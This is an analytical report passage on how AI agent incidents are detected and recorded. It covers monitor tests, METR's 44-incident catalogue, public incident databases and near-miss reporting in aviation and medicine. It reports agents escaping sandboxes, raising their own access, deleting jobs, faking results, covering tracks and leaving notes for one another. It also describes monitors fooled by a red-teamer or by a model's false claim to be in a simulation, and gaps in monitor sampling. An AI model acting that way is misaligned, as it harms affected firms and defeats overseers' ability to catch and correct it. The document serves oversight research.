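Anthropic's two searches for break-ins have the same problem. Anthropic reported in September that the second search found the four incidents staff already knew of and nothing else as serious. The formula gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which suggests that the list is complete, but four incidents are too few to establish this. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 53%. The searches also may not have been independent, since both relied on AI models to read transcripts. The result is reassuring mainly because the second search was so much broader than the first.

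### Testing a monitor on known cases

A company can check a monitor on cases whose answers the company already knows, so that it doesn't depend on what staff happen to notice. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) checked a monitor for cheating in its own tests against examples that people had identified by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* describes a similar exercise. The model that monitors the company's internal coding agents caught 91% of 187 artificial attack scenarios. On two sets of test traces from outside researchers, it caught all 37 in one and 98% of the 46 in the other. It also caught all five real traces that staff had edited by hand to include misbehavior. Those five are the closest to ordinary work, but by the calculation above, that result is compatible with a miss rate of 45%. Anthropic did not test the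 second model, which discards likely false alarms before a person looks and could also discard real cases that the first model flagged.

None of these tests involved an opponent who adapts to the monitor. To test that, METR sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic and act as a misbehaving model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have exposed the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. AI models do this kind of planning in written reasoning, which monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

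That argument depends on the agent's reasoning accurately reflecting what it is doing. Anthropic later checked whether its new monitors of this type would have caught the three break-ins it had studied in depth. They would have missed the one involving the malicious software package, because they accepted the model's written claim to be in a simulation and rated its actions as harmless. Anthropic's separate live monitors caught the behavior reliably. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that UK AISI's tests of new models showed a weakening in many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor, in some cases faster than the institute had expected.

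### METR's 44 incidents

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside study of agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information. The report became known for 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists agents escaping sandboxes, raising their own access rights, inventing results and trying to cover their tracks.

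Only two of the 44 came from the four companies' internal files. METR's online catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, gives the breakdown.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards (reports on new models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the study, sharing anonymously | 2 |

METR used an AI agent to search public documents and kept every incident described in enough detail. It also quickly reviewed its own tests, found more than 100 cheating solutions, and picked the most interesting examples. Because of how METR selected them, the 44 incidents can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave or to compare companies. Nearly half come from Anthropic's system cards, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more.

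In 25 of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection, so asking users to check results more carefully might not have helped. METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

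The catalogue includes only incidents that somebody found and wrote down, so an incident in which the agent erased the evidence would probably be missing. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Two months later, some of OpenAI's agents were leaving false results in their traces.

METR found its own 18 incidents by reviewing test runs. It classifies the other 26 by where it obtained them, which doesn't show whether an employee, a monitor or a victim noticed first. The answer seems to vary even for a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is involved in 13 of the incidents. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic put the model through a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, but the most concerning behavior emerged only afterward, in monitored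 use. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had told the model to try to escape its sandbox, and the researcher in charge learned from an unexpected email that it had succeeded.

### What only monitors can cover

Staff cannot realistically find rare behavior by reading traces. OpenAI's figures imply fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions. Someone who read 100 session traces a day would need, on average, at least 100 working days to find one.

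People also stop paying attention. Anthropic's coding tool usually asks the user to approve any command that isn't on a permitted list. The company's February report says that this review appears weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because users rarely see anything malicious. Most users let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

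An automated monitor doesn't tire, but it may read only a small part of the traffic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's summary, lists the rates for Anthropic's internal use. One monitor read all the reasoning from common types of agent. Another, which also saw the instructions, read 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of everything else. At 0.2%, a single harmful command has a one in 500 chance of being read. If agents repeat that command in 1,500 separate sessions, the monitor has about a 95% chance of reading it at least once. Sampling at such low rates can therefore detect a widespread problem but miss a single disastrous action, which is the kind of event staff are most likely to notice.

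A monitor can also be off without anyone knowing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled misuse filters for outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, along with the log of flagged messages. These filters screened chats, not agents, but the same fault in an agent monitor would produce eleven months without alerts, which staff could mistake for good behavior. Regularly sending the monitor a planted case and checking that an alert arrives would expose such a fault quickly.

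Staff can dismiss a real problem that automated monitoring has caught. While checking its training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

### What staff notice that a trace does not show

Whether an agent's action made sense for the business often depends on facts that nobody recorded where the agent or the monitor could read them. Suppose the manufacturer's accounts agent pays a supplier's invoice on time, for the right amount and with the right approvals. The purchasing manager knows that the company is disputing the delivery and had agreed by phone to withhold payment. A monitor has no reason to flag the payment because nothing in the trace looks wrong, but the manager sees the mistake immediately.

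People can also notice an incident from its effects, without reading a trace, as the researcher who received the email from Mythos Preview did. In an ordinary firm, a customer might ask about a message nobody meant to send, or an engineer might find that a setting has changed overnight. They may not know that an agent was involved, so a reporting system that accepts only "AI incidents" would lose some of their reports.

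An agent's effects can also appear in a system that no monitor connects to the agent. In a case that ai.rud.is recounts from Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the sub-agent meant to remove only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

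Ordinary security tools also sometimes detect these effects. UK AISI once gave a model a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and this set off a security alert.

Unlike automated monitoring, staff reporting depends on novelty. Anthropic's employees report odd behavior through a thumbs-down button and internal chat channels, and the company says they are especially inclined to do so in the first days of a new model. A fall in reports after a few weeks may mean that the model is behaving well, or only that people have grown used to its odd behavior.

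A firm with both automated monitoring and staff reports can learn more from them than can be learned from OpenAI's statement. For each confirmed case, it could record whether staff or the monitor detected the behavior first, whether the other also detected it, and how conspicuous it was. The firm could then estimate the monitor's miss rate separately for conspicuous and inconspicuous cases. The estimate for inconspicuous cases will stay rough unless staff also report small oddities, and do so before they know whether the monitor has raised an alert.

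## What public AI incident databases record and miss

Public databases cover thousands of organizations, while company reports and monitoring records each cover only one. Anyone can search the databases, but they include only events that have become public, and few of the near misses that firms would most like to learn from ever do.

### How the main collections work

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, takes its entries from published sources such as news articles, court filings and company disclosures. Anyone can submit a source, and people review each submission. The database depends on a very small staff. It names two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and its founder, Sean McGregor, and credits Atherton alone with 902 new incidents. The number in the title of McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) is the count of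 source documents in May 2026. By late July, these and later additions formed 1,597 incident records.

According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor files each source as a report, then attaches it to an existing incident or opens a new one. A new incident must be a specific event, supported by at least one adequate source, in which AI played a causal role in harm or near harm. AI played a causal role if the same harm probably would not have happened without it. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, then enters the date, the developer, the deployer, the systems involved and whoever was harmed. Many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the editors do not rule on whether every claim is true.

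The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* instead uses software to collect news coverage and group articles about the same event. AI then writes a summary and an explanation of why the event qualifies. Labels give the country, industry, type of harm and the system's level of autonomy. In mid-September 2026 the monitor had about 17,000 entries, more than ten times AIID's total, but many of them are not events in AIID's sense. Of the 16 most recent entries, eight were hazards rather than incidents, including a bank chief executive's general warning about AI and a debate over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. AIID's editors normally exclude forecasts and general criticism.

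The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also accepts public submissions. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, requires a sudden disruption or crisis that has come to public attention and has caused or might cause harm. Under the OECD's definition, potential harm is not enough.

AIID's rule on near harm is narrower than an operator needs. Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed usually doesn't count. Suppose the manufacturer's accounts agent had a built-in address filter that stopped it from sending out the supplier list. AIID would probably not record this as an incident even if the company published it, yet the company would want to know that its agent had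 tried. The notes that agents left for one another in OpenAI's package store in May had not yet harmed anyone. If OpenAI had published the sighting at the time, an AIID editor would probably have filed it as an "issue", the database's term for a hazard without a qualifying event.

### One agent incident in the databases

The break-in at Hugging Face is among the best-documented agent incidents, so it is a good test of how much detail reaches a database. An OECD entry dated September 4, 2026 and titled "OpenAI AI Agents Cause Security Breach and Copyright Lawsuit" combines the break-in with an unrelated lawsuit over the use of news articles to train AI. The summary correctly states that agents in a security test coordinated, escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, but the explanation of why this was an incident is instead about the agents' unauthorized posts on outside websites.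 The date is about eight weeks after the break-in and presumably reflects later news coverage. The software also seems to create duplicate entries, since those dated September 10 and 11 appear to describe the same Anthropic report on misuse of Claude.

An AIID editor following the guide would produce a cleaner record, with the July date of the event, OpenAI as both developer and deployer, and Hugging Face as the harmed party. The editor would also tag it "AI agent systems", a label that requires evidence of consequential, multi-step action through tools or permissions. The case also fits AIAAIC's definition, since it was public, disruptive and harmful. But neither AIID nor the OECD has fields for most of what an investigator would ask about.

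| Question | OECD entry | OpenAI's and METR's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was involved? | Not given | More than one, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What was the task? | "Internal security tests" | ExploitGym; most tasks the agents discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved |
| What could the agents reach? | Not given | An internal package store, through a shared login and later with administrator rights |
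| What did the agents write? | Not given | Over 70,000 messages and files; METR studied about 1,300 traces |
| When did staff first notice something? | Not given | Around late May, about six weeks before the break-in |

An AIID record can lead a reader to more of this than its short description suggests, because editors keep the full text of each source and link to important documents such as technical postmortems. But editors can only preserve what someone has published, and few operators publish as much as OpenAI did. One AIID record from February 2026 concerns an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source tool, that reportedly tried to delete a Meta safety director's emails despite her commands to stop. To find out why the commands failed, an investigator would need the trace and the agent's permissions. The investigator would also need the exact model version because, as Atherton and McGregor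 caution, a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

The OECD has also drafted a common reporting framework that standards bodies are considering as a basis for their own. *When it comes to AI incidents* notes that the framework omits how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw, how widely the flaw is known and whether other products share the affected component. For agents, that component is often the model. If a report doesn't name the model, a reader can't tell whether two odd events at different firms might have the same origin.

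### Collections of agent failures

Only a small part of AIID concerns agents. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton sorted the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27, political influence for 25, and a group covering agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse for 11. At least six of those 11 involved outsiders using or manipulating AI. In one, someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. That leaves at most five in which an agent could have gone wrong without an outsider's involvement.

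Halamish and Tokarev (2026), who work for the data security company Cyera, searched more widely in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on AIID, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses. Of these, 188 (about one in 39 of the original records) involved harm with no outside attacker.

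Some of their examples come from complaints that users posted on GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. One user reported that a coding agent had deleted large parts of a Windows drive while running unattended for about 40 minutes. The press may never cover such complaints, so a collection that includes them can give a better idea of everyday failures than one that relies on news reports.

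However, Cyera's collection is weak as a count. Its three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 rather than 188 or 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. They also use "agent-inflicted" loosely, applying it, for example, to the exposure of customer records at Sears Home Services, which they link to misconfigured storage or access controls. Cyera also benefits commercially if companies believe the problem is large and growing.

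Sixty-five cases involved deleted data or destroyed code, 23 involved silent errors such as fabricated records or faked test results, and 22 involved exposed data or secrets. Halamish and Tokarev believe that exposures and excessive permissions are heavily underreported, because a firm can fix them quietly or never notice them. Their view fits the company accounts, in which deleted databases were discovered immediately and less visible errors much later.

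METR's catalogue of 44 incidents is the closest equivalent from a research organization, but most of its cases come from tests and developers' own publications. Academic researchers do not appear to have published a comparable collection of agent failures in ordinary workplaces.

### What companies keep to themselves

AIID's founders hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own incident collections. Eight years after starting work on the database, McGregor writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that this has not happened as hoped, and attributes much of the companies' reluctance to liability. Someone who sues over a harmful product may be able to obtain the maker's internal documents, and a frank account of what went wrong would help the plaintiff's case. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes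 but aren't called incident reports.

A survey cited in Kiteworks' *AI Agent Incidents* gives a rough idea of how many incidents stay private. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Token Security, a security company, found that 65% of organizations had experienced at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the past year. The figure may be inflated, since companies that sell security products benefit from a high number and respondents may have counted trivial events. But even if the true share were a tenth of that, 10,000 organizations would have had at least 650 incidents in one year, while Cyera verified 344 worldwide in nearly three years.

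Companies also omit most incidents that are already public from their financial reports. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with the 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and kept those involving a US-listed company that files domestic reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which left 307 incidents at 21 companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual and quarterly reports from the next 12 months, and the shorter reports it filed after major events, for terms related to the incident, the technology and the type of harm. They read the matching passages in context and recorded the most specific disclosure.

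| Most specific disclosure within 12 months | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

A second look at the three cases with only a legal consequence moved one, at General Motors, into the top row, bringing that row's total to five. A full reading of all the relevant filings for 40 incidents, drawn at random from the bottom two rows, found no specific disclosure that the search had missed. The few incidents that were disclosed to investors involved large costs or legal proceedings. Zillow, for example, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi unit, Cruise.

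The companies may not have broken any rule. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and no general US duty to report AI incidents applied during the period. Some may also have discussed an incident in a press release or on an earnings call, which Chincholikar and Chawla did not search. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and the sample leaves out private companies, which would include OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the search began with AIID's list, it can't show how many incidents are missing from both AIID and the filings. But it suggests that filings will do little to fill the gaps in public databases. *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector*, by the IT services company HCLTech, also reports finding no explicit references to AI incidents in SEC filings.

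### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

AIID's quarterly additions have grown. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, Atherton's roundup of February 2026 has 108 for the next three months, and the figure for May to July 2026 was 148. Cyera's count rose more abruptly, from only 27 cases between January and November 2025 to a sharp increase from December. It is tempting to conclude that agents are becoming more dangerous, but the number of recorded incidents depends on three quantities:

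recorded incidents = *U* × *r* × *p*

Here *U* is the amount of agent use, *r* is the number of incidents per unit of use, and *p* is the share of incidents that become public and enter the database. Suppose firms run a million agent sessions in one year, one session in 10,000 leads to an incident, and a tenth of the incidents become public. The database gains 10 records. The next year firms run 10 million sessions, one in 20,000 leads to an incident, and a fifth of the incidents become public. The database gains 100 records, even though the incident rate per session has halved.

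Nobody knows *U* for agents. McGregor draws a comparison with self-driving cars, which can become safer per mile yet expose more people to risk because they drive more miles. Agents have no agreed equivalent of a mile. A session may involve one harmless lookup or a whole day of changes to live systems, and most firms publish no usage figures. Halamish and Tokarev connect the jump in their count with the spread of coding agents, which would increase *U* whether or not *r* changed.

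The share of incidents that becomes public also varies. At least 15 of AIID's 148 additions from May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton worked backward through local coverage. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. One well-known case can lead to the disclosure of others. Anthropic searched its old test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so incidents from January and April became public months later. A chart by publication date would show a summer surge partly caused by that search.

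It is also unclear what counts as one incident. AIID's editors would normally treat a single bounded operation as one incident, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably get one record even though about 700 agents joined it. They might record Anthropic's 20 visa applications as one incident or several, depending on whether separate records would be useful. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses such ambiguities as a problem for anyone indexing incidents.

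The OECD also shows incidents as a percentage of all AI news, and says that this percentage has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. The percentage adjusts for growth in reporting on AI, but not for growth in its use. More articles about AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower it even if agents were no safer.

An operator can calculate a more useful figure for its own agents by counting sessions as well as alerts, as OpenAI did for its coding agents. The figure still depends on what the monitor can detect.

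### What the databases are still good for

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for incident information, including preventing repeats, revealing new risks, evaluating safety measures and pricing insurance. A single well-described case can be enough to prevent a repeat or reveal a new risk, but evaluating a safety measure or setting a premium usually requires an incident rate, which public databases can't provide.

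A firm about to give a coding agent access to its servers could read the deletion cases and check whether it has the same weaknesses. After reading about PocketOS, it could search its files for stray access tokens and move its backups to where those tokens don't give access, even without knowing how often agents misuse such tokens. It can also use public cases to show staff what is worth reporting, or stage similar incidents to test whether its monitors catch them.

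The databases can also help with triage. If an agent does something strange and AIID contains a similar case involving the same product, the investigator has reason to suspect the product as well as the firm's own settings. Finding the match may take several searches because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, no single classification scheme covers the whole database. An investigator who finds no match should not conclude that the problem is confined to one firm, because others may have seen the same behavior and told no one outside. For this reason, some firms may also need a confidential exchange.

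## What near-miss reporting has achieved in aviation and medicine

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an air traffic controller's instruction and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United shared the lesson with its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. In December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood the same kind of instruction and flew into the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

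The crash helped persuade the US government to set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, which is still running. Hospitals later adopted the idea, with weaker results. Together, the two industries have decades of evidence on what makes people report and what organizations can learn from the reports.

### How the aviation system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own reporting program in May 1975. Pilots had reason to avoid it, since the FAA can fine them or suspend their certificates. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognized that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program. It asked NASA to act as a third party, and the two agencies established the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. The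 FAA pays for the system, but NASA receives the reports and has no power to punish anyone.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System handles reports. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics and drone crews can file a report online or by post, describing either an event or a hazard that hasn't yet caused one. Two analysts, both experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for detailed analysis. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions, which is possible because the reports aren't anonymous when submitted.

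The reporter's name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. When the analysis is finished, NASA returns the strip to the reporter, removes any other identifying details and destroys the original report. A de-identified record of each fully analyzed report goes into a public database. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

Filing a report also gives some protection from penalties. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

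- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

Because NASA does not pass on the reporter's identity, this waiver matters mainly when the FAA learns of a violation another way. The pilot can then show the returned strip to prove they filed a report. A separate regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using the report itself in enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

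The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023 (106,087 for the year). Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so a drop in reports does not by itself show that flying has become safer.

When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the oval path aircraft fly while waiting, near a navigation beacon called Gipper. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern, so a pilot and a controller could each follow their chart correctly and expect the aircraft to turn in different directions. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy, said it was notifying the Chicago control center and expected to have the charts corrected by October 5.

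NASA presents this example as a success, but one example can't show how often alerts lead to changes. NASA can issue alerts but cannot order repairs. By the end of 2023, it had issued 7,436 alerts from nearly 2.07 million reports, about one for every 278. According to an older InvestigateWest article, about 10 part-time experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20%, on a budget that had been flat since 1997. The experts read everything quickly, then spend most of their time on a small share of the reports.

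### How much harm hospital reports capture

An airline near miss may leave no record except the crew's report, so no one can tell what share of near misses is reported to NASA. In medicine, researchers can search hospitals' detailed patient records for harm and compare what they find with what staff reported. This method doesn't depend on what staff happened to notice, unlike OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports.

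The best-known comparison of patient harm with hospital incident reports is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. The researchers drew a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, and doctors then examined 420 suspicious cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The researchers asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured these events, and 189 hospitals replied about 293 of them.

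The hospitals' reporting systems had captured 40 of the harmful events, and HHS OIG estimated that such systems nationwide captured 14% of the harm to Medicare patients. Staff reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the request for reports came about two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost or withheld them.

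For 62% of all events, administrators said staff probably hadn't filed a report because they didn't consider the event reportable. This was often because no one had made a visible error or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff normally reported but hadn't this time. These explanations came from administrators rather than the nurses and doctors involved, and administrators may be reluctant to suggest that staff were afraid to report.

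Reporting depended on the type of event. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Falls are sudden and obvious, and hospitals train staff to report them, whereas infections develop over days and staff may see them as a normal hazard of treatment. The researchers also interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals and found that none kept a list of events that staff had to report. The hospitals instead told staff to report all safety problems.

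HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed figures.

| | Patients discharged in 2008 | Patients discharged in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events compared | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
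| Not captured | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Where researchers looked | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting and other surveillance systems |
| Investigated by the hospital | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change | 5 | 11 |

The improvement from 14% to 35% does not show that staff became more willing to report, because the later study also counted other ways of finding harm. Hospitals had most often flagged the captured events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. The reasons for missing events had changed little. Staff often did not regard what had happened as harm, or the hospital did not normally record such events.

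Some incidents are reported much more often. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that reports to the FAA cover 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least 10 other reporting systems feed the main one, so a strike may still be recorded if one person doesn't report it. A bird strike is also hard to mistake for anything else, and it is rarely the pilot's fault. A misread prescription or a badly configured agent is harder to recognize and more likely to be the fault of the person who would report it.

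### Too many reports and too little learning

Carl Macrae, who studies how organizations learn from safety incidents, argued in 2015 that hospitals had copied the wrong part of aviation's practice, and wrote that "we collect too much and do too little." Airlines had spent decades learning to investigate serious events, and their investigators used incident reports to decide where to look. Hospitals, which had no comparable tradition of investigation, built online forms, databases and classification schemes.

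Macrae uses the example of patient falls, which made up about a fifth of 1.7 million reports in England's national system. Another report of a common type of fall adds little, and hospitals could count falls in other ways. Macrae argues that if staff keep reporting the same event, they are good at reporting but the organization isn't learning much from their reports.

Hospitals can receive too many reports and still capture few harmful events if staff send in many reports of familiar, conspicuous events and few of rare or gradual ones. The inspector general's findings fit this pattern. They also support Macrae on what happens after staff file reports. Of the 293 harmful events in the 2012 study, five led to a policy change through the reporting system, fewer than 2%.

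Macrae recommends that hospitals tell staff which risks currently matter most, while keeping a general category for anything else. Reports could be short, because early details are often wrong and a good investigation will establish the facts. Macrae also recommends sending reports to an independent safety team that answers to the board, since a line manager may filter out bad news or use a report to discipline someone.

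These proposals come from a comparison of industries, not an experiment, and Macrae somewhat overstates the contrast, since NASA also runs a large database and publishes statistics from it. But NASA's analysts see roughly a tenth as many reports as England's system, which received almost 1.1 million from acute hospitals in a single year, and they can call the person who filed a report when it looks important. A firm that asks thousands of employees to report odd agent behavior will need enough investigators to follow up in the same way.

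### Why better-led teams reported more errors

Amy Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether well-led hospital units make fewer drug errors, using eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about their units.

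Contrary to Edmondson's expectation, the units with the best-rated leaders tended to have the highest rates of detected errors. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient days. The correlation between the error rate and ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

One explanation is that staff in well-led units were more willing to disclose their errors. Edmondson had two pieces of evidence for this. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79. The correlation was 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception.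 Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad."

Suppose one unit makes 20 errors in a month and reports 15, while another makes 40 and reports five. Judged by reports alone, the first unit looks three times as dangerous, although it makes half as many errors. Edmondson could not separate actual errors from detected ones, and did not claim that the open units were safer. With only eight units, the correlations are also imprecise. But the study still gives strong reason not to judge a team by the number of errors it reports.

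*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) tested the same idea on a far larger scale, using 5.9 million reports from English hospitals. It compared each hospital's reporting rate for 2011 with measures of its performance. The rate had no significant relationship with patients' ratings of their care or with the number of deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A high rate was therefore not a sign of either good or bad care. Charles Vincent's 2007 editorial, *Incident reporting and patient safety*, similarly describes monthly incident counts as largely uninformative except as an index of staff's willingness to report. Pronovost, in *What to do with healthcare Incident Reporting Systems*, adds that such counts cannot measure changes over time.

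With AI agents, too, if the accounts department reports ten odd events in a month and the sales department reports none, the accounts staff may simply be paying more attention. A firm that rewarded managers for low report counts would teach them to discourage reports.

### What moves people to report

Safety specialists often recommend a "just culture", in which an organization does not punish honest mistakes but still holds people responsible for reckless or deliberate breaches. The FAA's waiver similarly covers inadvertent violations and excludes crimes. David Marx, who popularized the term in American healthcare, recommends consoling people after a simple slip, coaching them out of a risky habit whose danger they no longer notice, and disciplining them only for recklessness, meaning a conscious decision to take an unjustifiable risk.

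The evidence that blame deters reporting is consistent but weak. Howell and colleagues compared each English hospital's reporting rate with its staff's answers to a national survey. Hospitals reported somewhat more where staff said that the organization encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told staff about incidents (0.23), gave feedback on changes (0.20) and kept reports confidential (0.17). They reported somewhat less where staff said that the organization punished those involved (−0.18).

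These correlations are small, with the largest accounting for about 7% of the variation in how hospitals ranked. The researchers tested nine questions, so one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance. The question closest to a just culture, whether the hospital treated staff involved in incidents fairly, showed no significant relationship with reporting. The survey also can't show whether acting on reports encourages more of them or hospitals with more reports simply have more feedback to give.

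Feedback has slightly better support than fairness in this survey, and it comes up repeatedly in other research. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier studies of nurses, who file most hospital reports. Nurses were often unsure which events to report, feared punishment and doubted that anything would improve. Those who did report rarely received feedback. Depending on the study, between 32% and 65% of reports contained useful information about the working conditions behind an event.

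Reporting also takes staff time. A post on the physicians' blog KevinMD (2009) estimates that American hospitals spend 40 million hours a year writing, reading and acting on 30 million reports. That is 80 minutes per report, or $80 at the post's rate of $60 an hour. The annual cost at the writer's own hospital was $1.6 million. These are one doctor's rough estimates, but they include the time of everyone who handles a report. A firm could easily overlook much of that time if it counted only the minutes needed to fill in a form.

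Many people also prefer to fix a problem rather than report it. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* cites research showing that health workers usually do not report a safety problem they can fix themselves. Anita Tucker and Edmondson observed this in nurses at nine hospitals. Each nurse ran into a problem about once an hour, such as a missing drug or missing equipment. In 93% of cases, the nurse found a quick way around the problem and told nobody who could have prevented it from recurring. These were capable nurses in hospitals chosen for good nursing, but they were too busy to do more.

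An employee whose agent does something strange can often work around the problem even more easily, by closing the session and starting again. They may do this even if they don't fear punishment.

The SAFE Loop is meant to address several of these obstacles at once. Nurses help choose one type of medication problem, learn to write more useful reports, and report that problem for a set period. Investigators then interview staff and tell the unit what they found and what will change. Seferian and colleagues tried the method on two nursing units, revised it, and tried it on a third. The nurses liked it, and the researchers showed that the steps were practical. The pilots were not designed to show whether patients became safer. A trial that randomly assigned 20 units to the new method or to usual practice was still under way when the researchers published in June 2025.

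### Do near misses share causes with accidents?

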